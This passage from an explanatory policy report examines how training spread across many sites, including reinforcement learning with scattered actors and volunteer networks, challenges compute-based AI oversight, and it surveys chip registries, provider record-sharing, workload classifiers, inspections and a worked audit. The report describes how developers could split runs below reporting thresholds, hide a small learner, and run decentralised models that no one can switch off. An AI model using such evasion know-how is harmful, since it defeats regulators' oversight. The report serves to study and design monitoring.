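Billing records are not enough, because they usually show how long a customer rented the accelerators but not how heavily they were used. If the actors ran at 10 percent utilisation instead of 20, the total would be 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the company would not be a provider. The total reaches the threshold at about 14 percent utilisation. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent of the reported figure, here 4.7 to 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that includes the threshold.

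Alternatively, the company can count the tokens its actors generated and multiply by two FLOP per weight, which requires no utilisation data from the cloud providers. But the learner's logs would omit any rollouts that an actor discarded before sending, so each site must record everything it generates.

The company also needs to find out from the base model's developer how much compute the original training used. If it cannot obtain or estimate this figure, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a base model with systemic risk. The example run exceeds that threshold as well.

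The Commission can demand evidence for these figures. It sent its first binding requests for information to model providers on 29 August 2026, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. This power applies to the model's provider, so the Californian company would have to account for machines it only rented. The company would be wise to require the necessary records in its contracts with all three cloud providers before training starts, because it may not be able to reconstruct them afterwards.

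## Whether dispersed training weakens oversight through computing power

The Californian company's records are useful to a regulator only if the company reports honestly. A developer that wanted to avoid the rules could hide its run more easily by spreading the machines over many sites. Dispersal matters much less when a company trains openly at several sites, because the authorities know whom to question. A volunteer network is also easy to notice, but it could become hard to stop. Reinforcement learning makes oversight harder still, because most of the machines can work at small, scattered sites and anyone can download a strong base model.

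### The argument and three cases

The argument that dispersed training undermines compute governance has four premises:

1. Governments oversee AI training through large, visible clusters.
2. Developers can train capable models without such clusters.
3. Some developers have a reason to do so.
4. Authorities would not notice these runs in another way.

The table gives a short answer for three kinds of developer.

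| Premise | Company openly using several sites | Developer avoiding regulation | Open volunteer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight relies on large clusters | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Capable models don't need them | No, each site is itself large | Unproven for leading models | Yes, for models about as good as those of 2023 |
| The developer has a reason | Yes, to get enough electricity | Depends on how strict the rules are | Yes, to pool hardware |
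| Authorities would not notice | No | Possibly | No, the projects recruit in public |

### What oversight relies on

The EU and California count a model's total training compute wherever the machines are, so existing laws depend less on large clusters than the argument suggests. The weakness is in checking the count because, as Ansari points out, the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures and none has an independent technical way to verify them.

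Officials can work around this weakness when a company operates openly, because it has staff, customers and contracts, and the European Commission can demand its records. A developer avoiding regulation will not report, so a government has to find the training run itself, which is easiest when the run is in a building that draws more than 100 megawatts. In a volunteer network with no coordinator, nobody would have a clear duty to report.

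Kryś and colleagues warn of compute structuring, in which a developer divides a training run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. The term comes from banking, where some customers split a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid a report. The developer still has the same duty under a law based on total compute, but each provider sees only its own part and may not recognise the run. Low-communication training makes splitting a run more practical, though Kryś and colleagues are uncertain how likely anyone is to attempt compute structuring.

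### Training without a large cluster

A company that spreads a training run across several sites to get more electricity still needs each site to be large. Even in Epoch AI's plan for a 10 GW run, each of the 23 sites would draw roughly 300 MW or more.

Volunteers have trained a model, Covenant-72B, without any large site, but it is not a leading model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates in his newsletter (*ImportAI 449*) that the run used about 160 chips at a time, while developers train leading models on tens or hundreds of thousands.

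That gap is less reassuring if the concern is models reaching a fixed level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The largest training runs over the internet use about a thousandth of the compute of leading ones. Even if these runs never grew, they could produce models that match today's leading ones in about six years at the slow rate and under two years at the fast one. This assumes the better methods work equally well over slow links.

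A developer avoiding regulation needs as much compute as anyone else. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, with less than 2 percent of it in any one data centre. A few large companies own most of these chips, however. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that developers could use dispersed hardware to evade rules aimed at large clusters, and that regulations must be designed to detect and prevent this. Its analysis extrapolates well beyond the scales that anyone has tested.

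### Why a developer would do it

Large companies spread training runs across data centres to get enough electricity, and they gain little by hiding the runs. Current law mostly requires them to assess risks, keep records and publish documents. Concealing a run to avoid this work would risk fines and make training less efficient.

A treaty that banned large training runs would give a determined developer much more reason to hide one. The third premise therefore becomes more plausible as rules become stricter, and developers' behaviour under today's fairly light rules is weak evidence of how they would respond to a ban.

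Volunteer projects want to pool hardware, and investors are funding start-ups in the field. Kryś and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that the best-known of these had raised about $145 million. Some developers also want to weaken the large companies' hold on computing power. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) lists the properties that make compute governable and states that a decentralised training protocol "attacks this bottleneck directly". The stated aim is to let smaller groups train capable models, but decentralised training would also make compute a less useful means of control.

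### What authorities would still notice

In March 2025, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about dispersed training were overstated. Only around a dozen companies owned data centres that could supply enough compute for a leading model, even across several locations. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already knew which customers rented large amounts of compute. The sites would still be too big to hide, and officials could also see the fibre construction needed to connect them.

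The point about fibre has been weakened most by later results. Actors can now work over ordinary internet connections if the learner sends them only the weights that have changed, so a government can't rely on finding them by looking for new cables.

The point about large sites still applies to pre-training a leading model, but not to smaller runs or to the actors in reinforcement learning. Each contributor to Covenant-72B needed only one server with eight accelerators.

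The point about chips and their owners has held up best. Low-communication training changes where developers can use chips but does not reduce the number they need, and splitting a run into many copies increases that number. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful. But chip records are incomplete. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may not appear in any formal records, and that more untracked hardware makes dispersed training more dangerous. People already own many consumer machines that can work as actors for small models, too.

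Cloud providers' knowledge is useful, but it is divided among them. Heim and Pilz therefore suggested that providers share information through a government programme.

The reply therefore remains strong for open companies and for the pre-training of leading models, but it is weaker for a developer that starts with a published model and adds reinforcement learning. Volunteer networks operate openly. They publish their results and advertise for contributors, and some run public dashboards.

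### What reinforcement learning changes

Transformer warned at the end of its article that reinforcement learning might remove the need for large facilities and new fibre. Experiments have since shown that actors can be scattered. INTELLECT-2, for example, used more than 800 machines for its rollouts, by Epoch AI's count.

The learner is still a point of control. INTELLECT-2 had its learner in one central cluster. If an authority had shut that cluster down, the run would have stopped until someone set up another learner. Shutting down one actor would only have slowed the run slightly.

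But the learner may be hard to find. In the Californian example, it has 600 of the 6,000 accelerators. At about 0.7 kilowatts each, these would draw around 0.4 megawatts before cooling, so an inspector looking for unusually large power supplies would miss them. Finding the learner would stop the run but reveal only a small part of the compute used.

The base model is the other point of control. Pre-training a leading model still takes a large cluster or several well-connected ones. If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders need its permission to train the model further, so a government that oversees the developer can also influence all later training of that model.

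Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can continue the training, as Cursor and Prime Intellect did. The large cluster that trained the base model may be in another country and may have finished its work long before. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models total around a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download at 1 Gbit/s. It is practically impossible to withdraw weights that thousands of people have copied, so a government could control them only before publication.

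How much this matters depends on how much later training can improve a model. Cursor used scattered actors to turn a public model into the much better Composer 2, though extra pre-training helped. Projects that used volunteers' machines have achieved large gains only with small models, and Prime Intellect ran the reinforcement learning for its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, centrally. Nobody has yet shown that a loose network can match Cursor's result at the frontier.

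### The spread of capable models

Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to be one of several ways for more groups to obtain powerful AI. Today it adds little to what is already available. The public can download Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, while the best-documented model trained by volunteers is roughly comparable to one that Meta released in 2023.

Volunteer training would matter more if companies stopped publishing their models' weights, because groups that now download a strong model would have a reason to pool their hardware and train one. Epoch AI expects such models to trail the frontier, but not by much, as methods and hardware become more efficient. It concludes that decentralised projects limit which models regulation can reach, at least where enforcement relies on training happening in large data centres.

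Kryś and colleagues recommend assessing the marginal risk of decentralised AI, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models already allow. If decentralised models stay well behind and defences improve in time, governments may not need to intervene. They take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall.

### Stopping a run or a model

When one company controls all the sites, a government can stop a training run by ordering that company to end it, whether the run uses one data centre or 20. Kryś and colleagues worry about networks in which the computers coordinate directly with one another. If some drop out, the rest reorganise and continue, so officials have no obvious place to intervene.

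*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) gives the most detailed account of this danger. Long works at Pluralis Research, which develops such networks. In the proposed system, contributors receive part-ownership of a model in return for computing power, and the model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it. Participants would have to withdraw at about the same time to stop it. If the model earned money, those who withdrew would give up income, and newcomers would have a reason to replace them. Long considers the difficulty of stopping such a model the most significant long-term risk of the approach.

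Current networks are easier to stop. Long lists five properties a large volunteer network would need: it must work over ordinary internet connections, train models too large for any one machine, let members come and go, withstand sabotage and use mixed hardware. In 2024, no system had all five. Covenant-72B relied on a validator program to choose which contributions to accept, so whoever controlled that program could strongly influence the run.

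A dispute in April 2026 showed how unclear control can be, even in a network described as decentralised. Covenant AI, the organisation behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor, the blockchain network it had used to coordinate the model's training. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves still had authority over the network. Dare accused him of suspending token payments to Covenant AI's projects, among other things. Steeves denied having this power, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. If Dare is right, one person could remove much of the incentive to contribute, and a government could try to act through him. Otherwise, it would have to look for another point of control.

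Stopping people from running a finished model is a separate problem. Barnett notes that developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train a leading model but only a few to run it. *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style* describes the Petals network, where volunteers share the work of running a published model by each loading part of it. The model can have up to 405 billion weights. One with 70 billion weights produces up to 6 tokens per second for one user, which is fast enough for a chat, but a 16,000-token attempt at a hard task would take about 44 minutes at that speed. Kryś and colleagues argue that running a model for many users still requires specialised hardware, which governments can oversee.

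People can copy and run a published model no matter how its developer trained it, so dispersed training does not cause this problem. Long's proposal would prevent copying by stopping any participant from extracting the full weights. This would make it harder to remove a model's safeguards, but there would still be no way to switch off the network. Pluralis's reinforcement learning software did not yet have this protection in July 2026.

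### Who gains from decentralisation

Dispersing training across a company's own sites does little to spread power to others. Kryś and colleagues expect it to strengthen the leading companies by letting them grow past local limits on electricity. Claims of wider access are about decentralised training, in which many parties contribute.

Long argues that rising costs are leaving a few corporations and states in control of AI. With shared training, smaller countries could own part of a leading model and influence its design without paying for all of it. The training data and methods would be public, so users could look for hidden flaws. Kryś and colleagues add that owners of private data, such as records from cars, could help train a model without handing the data to a central company.

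These benefits are plausible for models of modest size. Influence would still be unequal, as Long acknowledges, because contributors with more computing power would have more say. Almost no household could have joined the Covenant-72B run, because it needed data-centre servers.

Long's claim that networks could outgrow the largest companies is much less certain. It rests partly on Bitcoin, whose miners used about 17 GW on average in 2022, roughly 70 times the power needed for the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. Bitcoin shows that payments can attract a huge amount of hardware, but not that the hardware will do useful training. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes a June 2026 preprint about Pearl, a blockchain that promised to turn cryptocurrency mining into AI work. According to the preprint, Pearl's network ran the equivalent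 of 320,000 gaming GPUs on random calculations that produced nothing useful for AI. A training network would need a cheap way to check each contribution, and Long found no effective method for leading models.

Central control over computing power also has dangers. Ansari warns that established companies could use the rules to keep out competitors, and that authoritarian governments could abuse them. Countries without much computing power would have little say in how the system worked. A network that no single party controls would protect its members from such abuse, but for the same reason it could be impossible to stop in an emergency.

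### Whether compute was the right thing to regulate

Some critics think compute thresholds would fail even if every run stayed in one building. The policy writer Dean Ball made this case in late 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers. Raising the threshold to spare them would leave out small models that have caught up with older large ones. For example, Ball says models with 8 billion weights matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months of its release. Reasoning models add another problem because they can perform better by using more computation after training.

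Ball thought dispersed training makes matters worse, because anyone trying to evade checks on cloud customers knows what threshold to stay below. He did not expect the leading American companies to hide their runs, and doubted that the most extreme forms of dispersal would work. Nobody knew then whether a run could span data centres with different owners or use different kinds of chip. Developers have since done both, though only at modest scale.

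These objections are strongest against using compute as a lasting measure of danger. Ball accepts that a threshold can work as a temporary way to get the largest developers to talk to the government. For the longer term, Ball wants governments to prepare for AI's effects rather than try to control it, warning that control could drive development "into the dark", as drug laws did with the drug trade.

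Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology goes further, arguing in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that "AI" is only a label for many uses of ordinary computing, which combine devices, networks, data and software. Mueller's later paper, *It's just distributed computing*, examines five proposals for governing AI and concludes that controlling its capabilities would require controlling all four elements. Mueller would regulate particular applications instead. Ansari calls Mueller's position the strongest sceptical one in the literature and says that supporters of compute governance must answer it.

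The best defence of compute governance is that governments do not need to control all computing as long as leading models depend on specialised chips that few firms make and few companies own in large numbers. Barnett, who supports restrictions, accepts that this defence weakens as training moves to smaller clusters and consumer machines. Governments could monitor smaller clusters, but this would be harder and more intrusive. Barnett thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

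Barnett and Mueller draw opposite conclusions from this difficulty. Barnett wants governments to track chips and keep their production concentrated now, because nobody will know in advance when it is too late. Mueller's approach does not require governments to know who is training what. It suits harms caused by an identifiable user, such as a bank that relies on a biased lending model. It offers much less protection if someone who ignores the law could cause a catastrophe with a single copy of a model.

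## Ways to monitor a run spread over many sites

An accelerator that generates rollouts does nearly the same work as one that answers customers' questions, so a visitor to one site may not be able to tell that it is helping to train a model. If the developer declares its run, matching records from the learner and the actors can be an inexpensive way to check. An undeclared run is much harder to find, and governments would have to combine chip records, customer checks, inspections and tips from staff. Several of these tools improved in 2026, but none can reliably recognise rollouts on its own.

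### Why rollouts look like ordinary use

An accelerator loads a set of weights, reads a prompt and produces one token at a time, without computing gradients, whether it is generating rollouts or serving customers. Actors often run software that companies also use to serve customers, such as vLLM. Fireworks AI, which ran Cursor's actors, also serves models to other customers.

An actor, however, gets new weights every few minutes or hours, while a company serving customers usually keeps the same version for much longer. An actor also makes many attempts at each task and sends them all to one place, along with the token probabilities. But a cloud provider that respects its customers' privacy does not read their prompts, and a company that is only testing a model may also repeat the same tasks many times.

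A learner is easier to recognise, because its accelerators exchange gradients at every update.

### Matching the records

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing was what the developer claimed and checking that nobody is using large amounts of computing without declaring it. The working paper, written for the research organisation RAND, covers the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, even if one organisation has spread them over many places.

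For a declared run, the learner can give each version of the weights a number and a hash, and each actor can log which versions it loaded and when. A site that serves customers would typically log the same hash for weeks, while an actor would log a new one after each update. Each actor also records how many tokens it generated, sent to the learner and discarded. The learner keeps its own list of what arrived, so an auditor who finds a mismatch knows which site to ask about it.

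Logs can be wrong, so the auditor should also rerun a random sample of rollouts with the stated weights, as INTELLECT-2's validators did. This check has to tolerate the small numerical differences that arise from using different chips and software.

Neither check reveals work that a site never recorded. To detect such work, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, which checks that permitted activities account for all large-scale use of the chips. If a site ran 1,000 accelerators all month but logged only enough tokens to occupy 600, the auditor would have to find out what the other 400 did.

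The other measures mostly help to find undeclared computing or to confirm what a developer has declared.

| Measure | What it observes | Status in December 2026 | Use for actors | Use for the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who holds which chips | Partial | Good, except for consumer chips | Good |
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | In use for some NVIDIA chips | Location only | Location only |
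| Customer checks | Who rents the chips | Part of US export controls | Good for rented chips | Good for rented chips |
| Sharing between providers | One customer's total use | Proposed | Good if all providers take part | Good if all providers take part |
| Workload classification | The type of computing | Tested with cooperative users | Weak | Better |
| Communication limits | Which chips exchange data | Proposed | Weak | Better |
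| Inspections | Equipment, records and connections | In use for export controls | By sampling | Good |
| Whistleblowing | What staff know | US federal bill pending | Weak | Better |

### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry would list each accelerator's serial number, owner and site. The manufacturer would make the first entry, and owners would report every later sale or move. Barnett expects new chips to be much easier to track than those already sold, because only a few factories make them. Owners would have to do some extra paperwork and reveal how much hardware they have.

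Parts of a chip registry are appearing. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A full registry would show who had enough chips for a learner or a large group of actors, but not what they were using them for. It would probably leave out gaming GPUs and personal computers.

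Location verification checks whether a chip is where its owner says it is. One method measures how long the chip takes to respond to a message from a server at a known place. Because the signal can't travel faster than light does in fibre, a chip that responds within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away. An extra delay of 0.3 milliseconds in network equipment makes the chip seem about 30 kilometres farther away than it is.

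NVIDIA offers a free monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence. It estimates where chips are from network delays and data the chips report, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Customers install an open-source program that can read this data but not change anything on the server, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the two newest generations of chips, Fleet Intelligence can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

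On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, probably around 1 percent of the world's stock or less. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not always Malaysia from Singapore.

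Congress may soon require some form of checking. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee approved in March gives the department up to a year and lets it accept site audits instead of electronic tracking.

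In the Californian company's run, such a rule would apply to actors in Canada and Japan but not to a learner whose chips stayed in the United States. Even a perfect location check would not show who was using a chip or whether its output went to a learner.

### Customer checks

Cloud providers can verify a customer's identity, owners and stated purpose, and keep a running total of its chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, without reading the customer's data or code.

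In November 2026, the United States made some checks a condition of its export controls. Under a Commerce Department rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

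The rule counts linked sites together. Its threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or roughly 750 H100s at about 15,800 units each. If a Chinese company rented 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, the rule would apply to the total of 900, even though no single site exceeded the threshold. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), linked sites include those that share resources or balance workloads as a single system. A learner and its actors probably fit this description, but each supplier would still have to find out about the other sites.

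Data centres outside the United States bear much of the burden. Suppliers must obtain records of a data centre's customer checks, including who owns the customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten says the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre refuses to provide enough information.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department previously said its export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and that it supported a bill to extend its powers.

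Customer checks work equally well for actors and learners, but only when the chips are rented. A company using its own data centre has no provider to check it, and volunteers who contribute their own machines may never deal with a cloud company.

### Sharing records between providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed giving cloud providers a formal role in keeping records and verifying what customers do. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) builds on this idea with a two-stage method for finding runs that a developer has split among several providers.

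In the first stage, a provider compares each job with thresholds for total computation, computing speed and the bandwidth between servers.

- If the job exceeds all three thresholds, or the customer declares it as training, the provider labels it "training".
- If it exceeds one or two, the label is "potentially training".
- If it exceeds none, the label is "non-training".

The threshold for total computation has to be well below the legal one, because a split run consists of smaller jobs. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations when the legal one is 10²⁶.

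The second stage combines one customer's suspicious jobs across providers. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time, someone inspects the customer's work.

In the Californian example, all four sites performed more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the first stage would flag them all. If the second stage used the EU's threshold for modified models, which is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in this case, the total of 6.77 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed it even though no single provider's share did.

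This approach produces many false alarms. A company using about 1,000 H100s for 60 days at 20 percent utilisation would also pass 10²⁴ FLOP, even if it used them only to serve customers. Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider a missed training run worse than an unnecessary inspection. They also propose replacing customers' names with identifiers, which would protect some commercial information.

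Providers already collect most of the data the method needs, but it is still a proposal, and Seferis and Fist do not measure how often it would be wrong. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support the training of a leading model. That is reasonable for pre-training, but reinforcement learning actors can run at many smaller companies.

The method also looks for large exchanges of data between jobs, and Seferis and Fist acknowledge that it would fail if the parts of a run exchanged almost no data. Reinforcement learning runs exchange more than that, because the actors still need new weights. But sending only the changed weights can cut this traffic a hundredfold, so regulators would need to account for these smaller messages when setting the data threshold. They would also need records of shared storage, which a run like Cursor's uses to deliver its weights.

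### Recognising the workload

Workload classification means inferring what a customer is doing from measurements such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. The best result Ansari cites is 95 percent accuracy in identifying AI training across ten model designs, from a classifier trained on records of a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Accuracy falls when training spans several providers, and nobody has systematically tested how well the classifiers work when users try to mislead them.

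When training jobs are rare, even a classifier with 95 percent accuracy can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are training, and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time for both kinds. It would flag 19 of the 20 training jobs but also 49 of the other 980, so about 72 percent of its alarms would be false.

This test measured whether a classifier could detect training, but actors run inference to generate rollouts. A classifier could therefore correctly label every actor's work as inference and still miss the training run. A regulator would need a test of whether the classifier can distinguish rollouts from inference for customers on similar models and hardware.

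Power monitoring has the same weakness. Electricity meters are already in place and can reveal a large cluster, but power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for this method. Rollout generation may draw steadier power than a service with less demand at night, but a provider can even out that service's power use by running other jobs overnight.

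These measurements are cheap because providers already collect many of them. The main burden on lawful users is having to explain false alarms. A learner should be easier to classify than an actor, though a small learner may not stand out from the workloads of a provider's other customers.

### Limits and meters in the hardware

One proposal, known as a fixed set, would use hardware to let each chip exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of others, such as those in the same server. Chips in different groups could then work together only over slow connections.

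This would affect a learner much more than its actors. The Californian company's learner has 600 accelerators in 75 servers, which need fast links to combine their gradients. An actor for a model of that size could fit in one server and receive its weights over an ordinary connection. Blocking slow connections too would stop the actors, but also stop the same chips from serving customers over the internet. Lawful users who need large clusters would have to get permission and might find it harder to rearrange or resell their equipment.

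Counters on the chips are another option. According to Ansari, a RAND analysis found that H100s already have them for FLOP, memory use and traffic between chips. Regulators could use these counters to check a cooperative company's logs. But engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to mislead an inspector.

A more secure design would put a separate processor inside a tamper-proof case to monitor every instruction and data transfer. The processor could measure actors and learners equally well. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take another four years for enough chips to have them. Nobody yet knows how much a separate processor would slow the chip down.

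Baker and colleagues also consider devices outside the chip, which owners could add to existing hardware. A network tap would copy the data passing between chips so that a secure computer could compare it with the declared work. The tap would capture gradient exchanges at a learner and arriving weights at an actor. Alternatively, power meters and other sensors could estimate how much computing took place. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress.

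### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with a registry, copy logs and question staff. They may also find out where a site sends its data. MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty that would ban large runs, argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that evidence at one site could reveal the whole network. It concludes that its methods together make a secret operation highly unlikely to succeed, but no real inspection programme has tested this.

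US officials already audit the locations of exported chips, and NVIDIA plans to keep visiting customers after delivery, but neither is meant to determine what the chips are training. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for including "periodic" audits without requiring random or short-notice ones, which would be more informative. A draft federal bill would require independent safety audits of AI companies, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

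Inspections can expose valuable secrets, including the model's weights. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend methods that let an inspector confirm a claim without seeing the underlying data. Visits still take staff time, and the time needed grows with the number of sites.

Whistleblowing requires no new technology. Whistleblowers are most useful at the organisation that runs the learner, where engineers know what they are training and why. An employee at a data centre that rents out machines to run actors may know only the customer's name. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends largely on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

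Existing ordinary whistleblower laws in the US protect people who report violations of the law, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. An employee who reported an illegally concealed run might be covered, but one who reported a lawful run because they thought it was dangerous might not.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and contractors who report legal violations, security weaknesses or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

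A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report illegal chip exports between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting fines. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed the bill and sent it to the House. The bill could help find smuggled chips but would not cover the misuse of legally exported ones.

### One declared run, from registration to audit

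If a regulator required the Californian company to make its whole run verifiable, most of the steps would use existing technology, although no government has such a verification system.

1. **Registration.** Before training, the company declares the base model's hash, its planned compute and its four sites, with the serial numbers of all 6,000 accelerators. Each cloud provider separately confirms its part under the same run number.
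2. **Location.** The regulator checks that the chips are in the declared countries.
3. **Logging.** The learner publishes new weights every ten minutes, or 8,640 times in 60 days, and records a hash for each version. The actors log the version they used for every token, since some may load new weights in the middle of a rollout.
4. **Reconciliation.** The regulator compares the actors' logs with the learner's and with the providers' records of chip use.
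5. **Audit.** Inspectors rerun a random sample of rollouts, visit the learner and some of the actor sites, and check that the finished model matches the last logged version.

The table shows what the regulator might find in step 4. The figures are hypothetical and in trillions of tokens.

| Actor site | Generated | Discarded at the site | Sent to the learner | Received by the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
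| First Canadian site | 12.3 | 0.3 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second Canadian site | 9.2 | 0.2 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Japan | 6.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

The Japanese site logged sending 0.8 trillion more tokens than the learner logged receiving. Generating the extra tokens took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, at two FLOP per weight per token. The learner's software may have rejected old rollouts before logging them, or the site may have sent some of its output elsewhere. The regulator would ask both operators for the detailed records.

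The regulator also compares the tokens with the chips' activity. At full speed for 60 days, the Japanese site's 1,200 accelerators could perform 6.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The logged tokens account for 20 percent of that. If the provider measured 25 percent utilisation, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP would remain unexplained. This check requires accurate measurement, because an error of two percentage points in utilisation corresponds to more than 10²³ FLOP.

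The computing costs are small. At eight bytes per token, the rollouts take up about 220 TB. Storing every version of the weights in full would take around 1,700 TB. If 1 percent of the weights change each time, saving only the changes, with a full copy every 50 versions, would take about 63 TB. Rerunning 0.1 percent of the rollouts would occupy 16 H100s for about ten days at 40 percent utilisation. At $2.49 per GPU-hour, that would cost roughly $10,000, compared with more than $21 million for the whole run. Staff, secure storage and the protection of trade secrets would probably cost much more than the computing.

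### Monitoring the learner or every actor

The learner is the best place to start because every update to the model happens there. One inspection can establish which base model the company used, what tasks it trained on and which rollouts it kept. In the example, the regulator would have to monitor 600 accelerators instead of 6,000.

The learner performed only 18 percent of the run's computation. If the law counts total compute, the regulator also needs the actors' records. Monitoring three actor sites is manageable, but a volunteer network could have hundreds, and monitoring them all would intrude on many private owners to check machines that each contribute very little.

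Random sampling reduces this burden but can miss problems confined to a few sites. If 3 of 50 actor sites misreport their work and the regulator inspects 5 at random, it has a 28 percent chance of visiting at least one of the three. If 15 sites misreport, the chance rises to 85 percent.

If a run is undeclared, the regulator may find an actor first and have to trace the learner from it. An actor keeps receiving new weights, so its records may show where they come from. Baker and colleagues limit most of their methods to operations with thousands of chips, because smaller ones can fall within the measurements' margin of error and involve few potential whistleblowers. A learner with 600 accelerators would be below that scale on its own, so the regulator would need to recognise that the learner and its actors belong to the same run.
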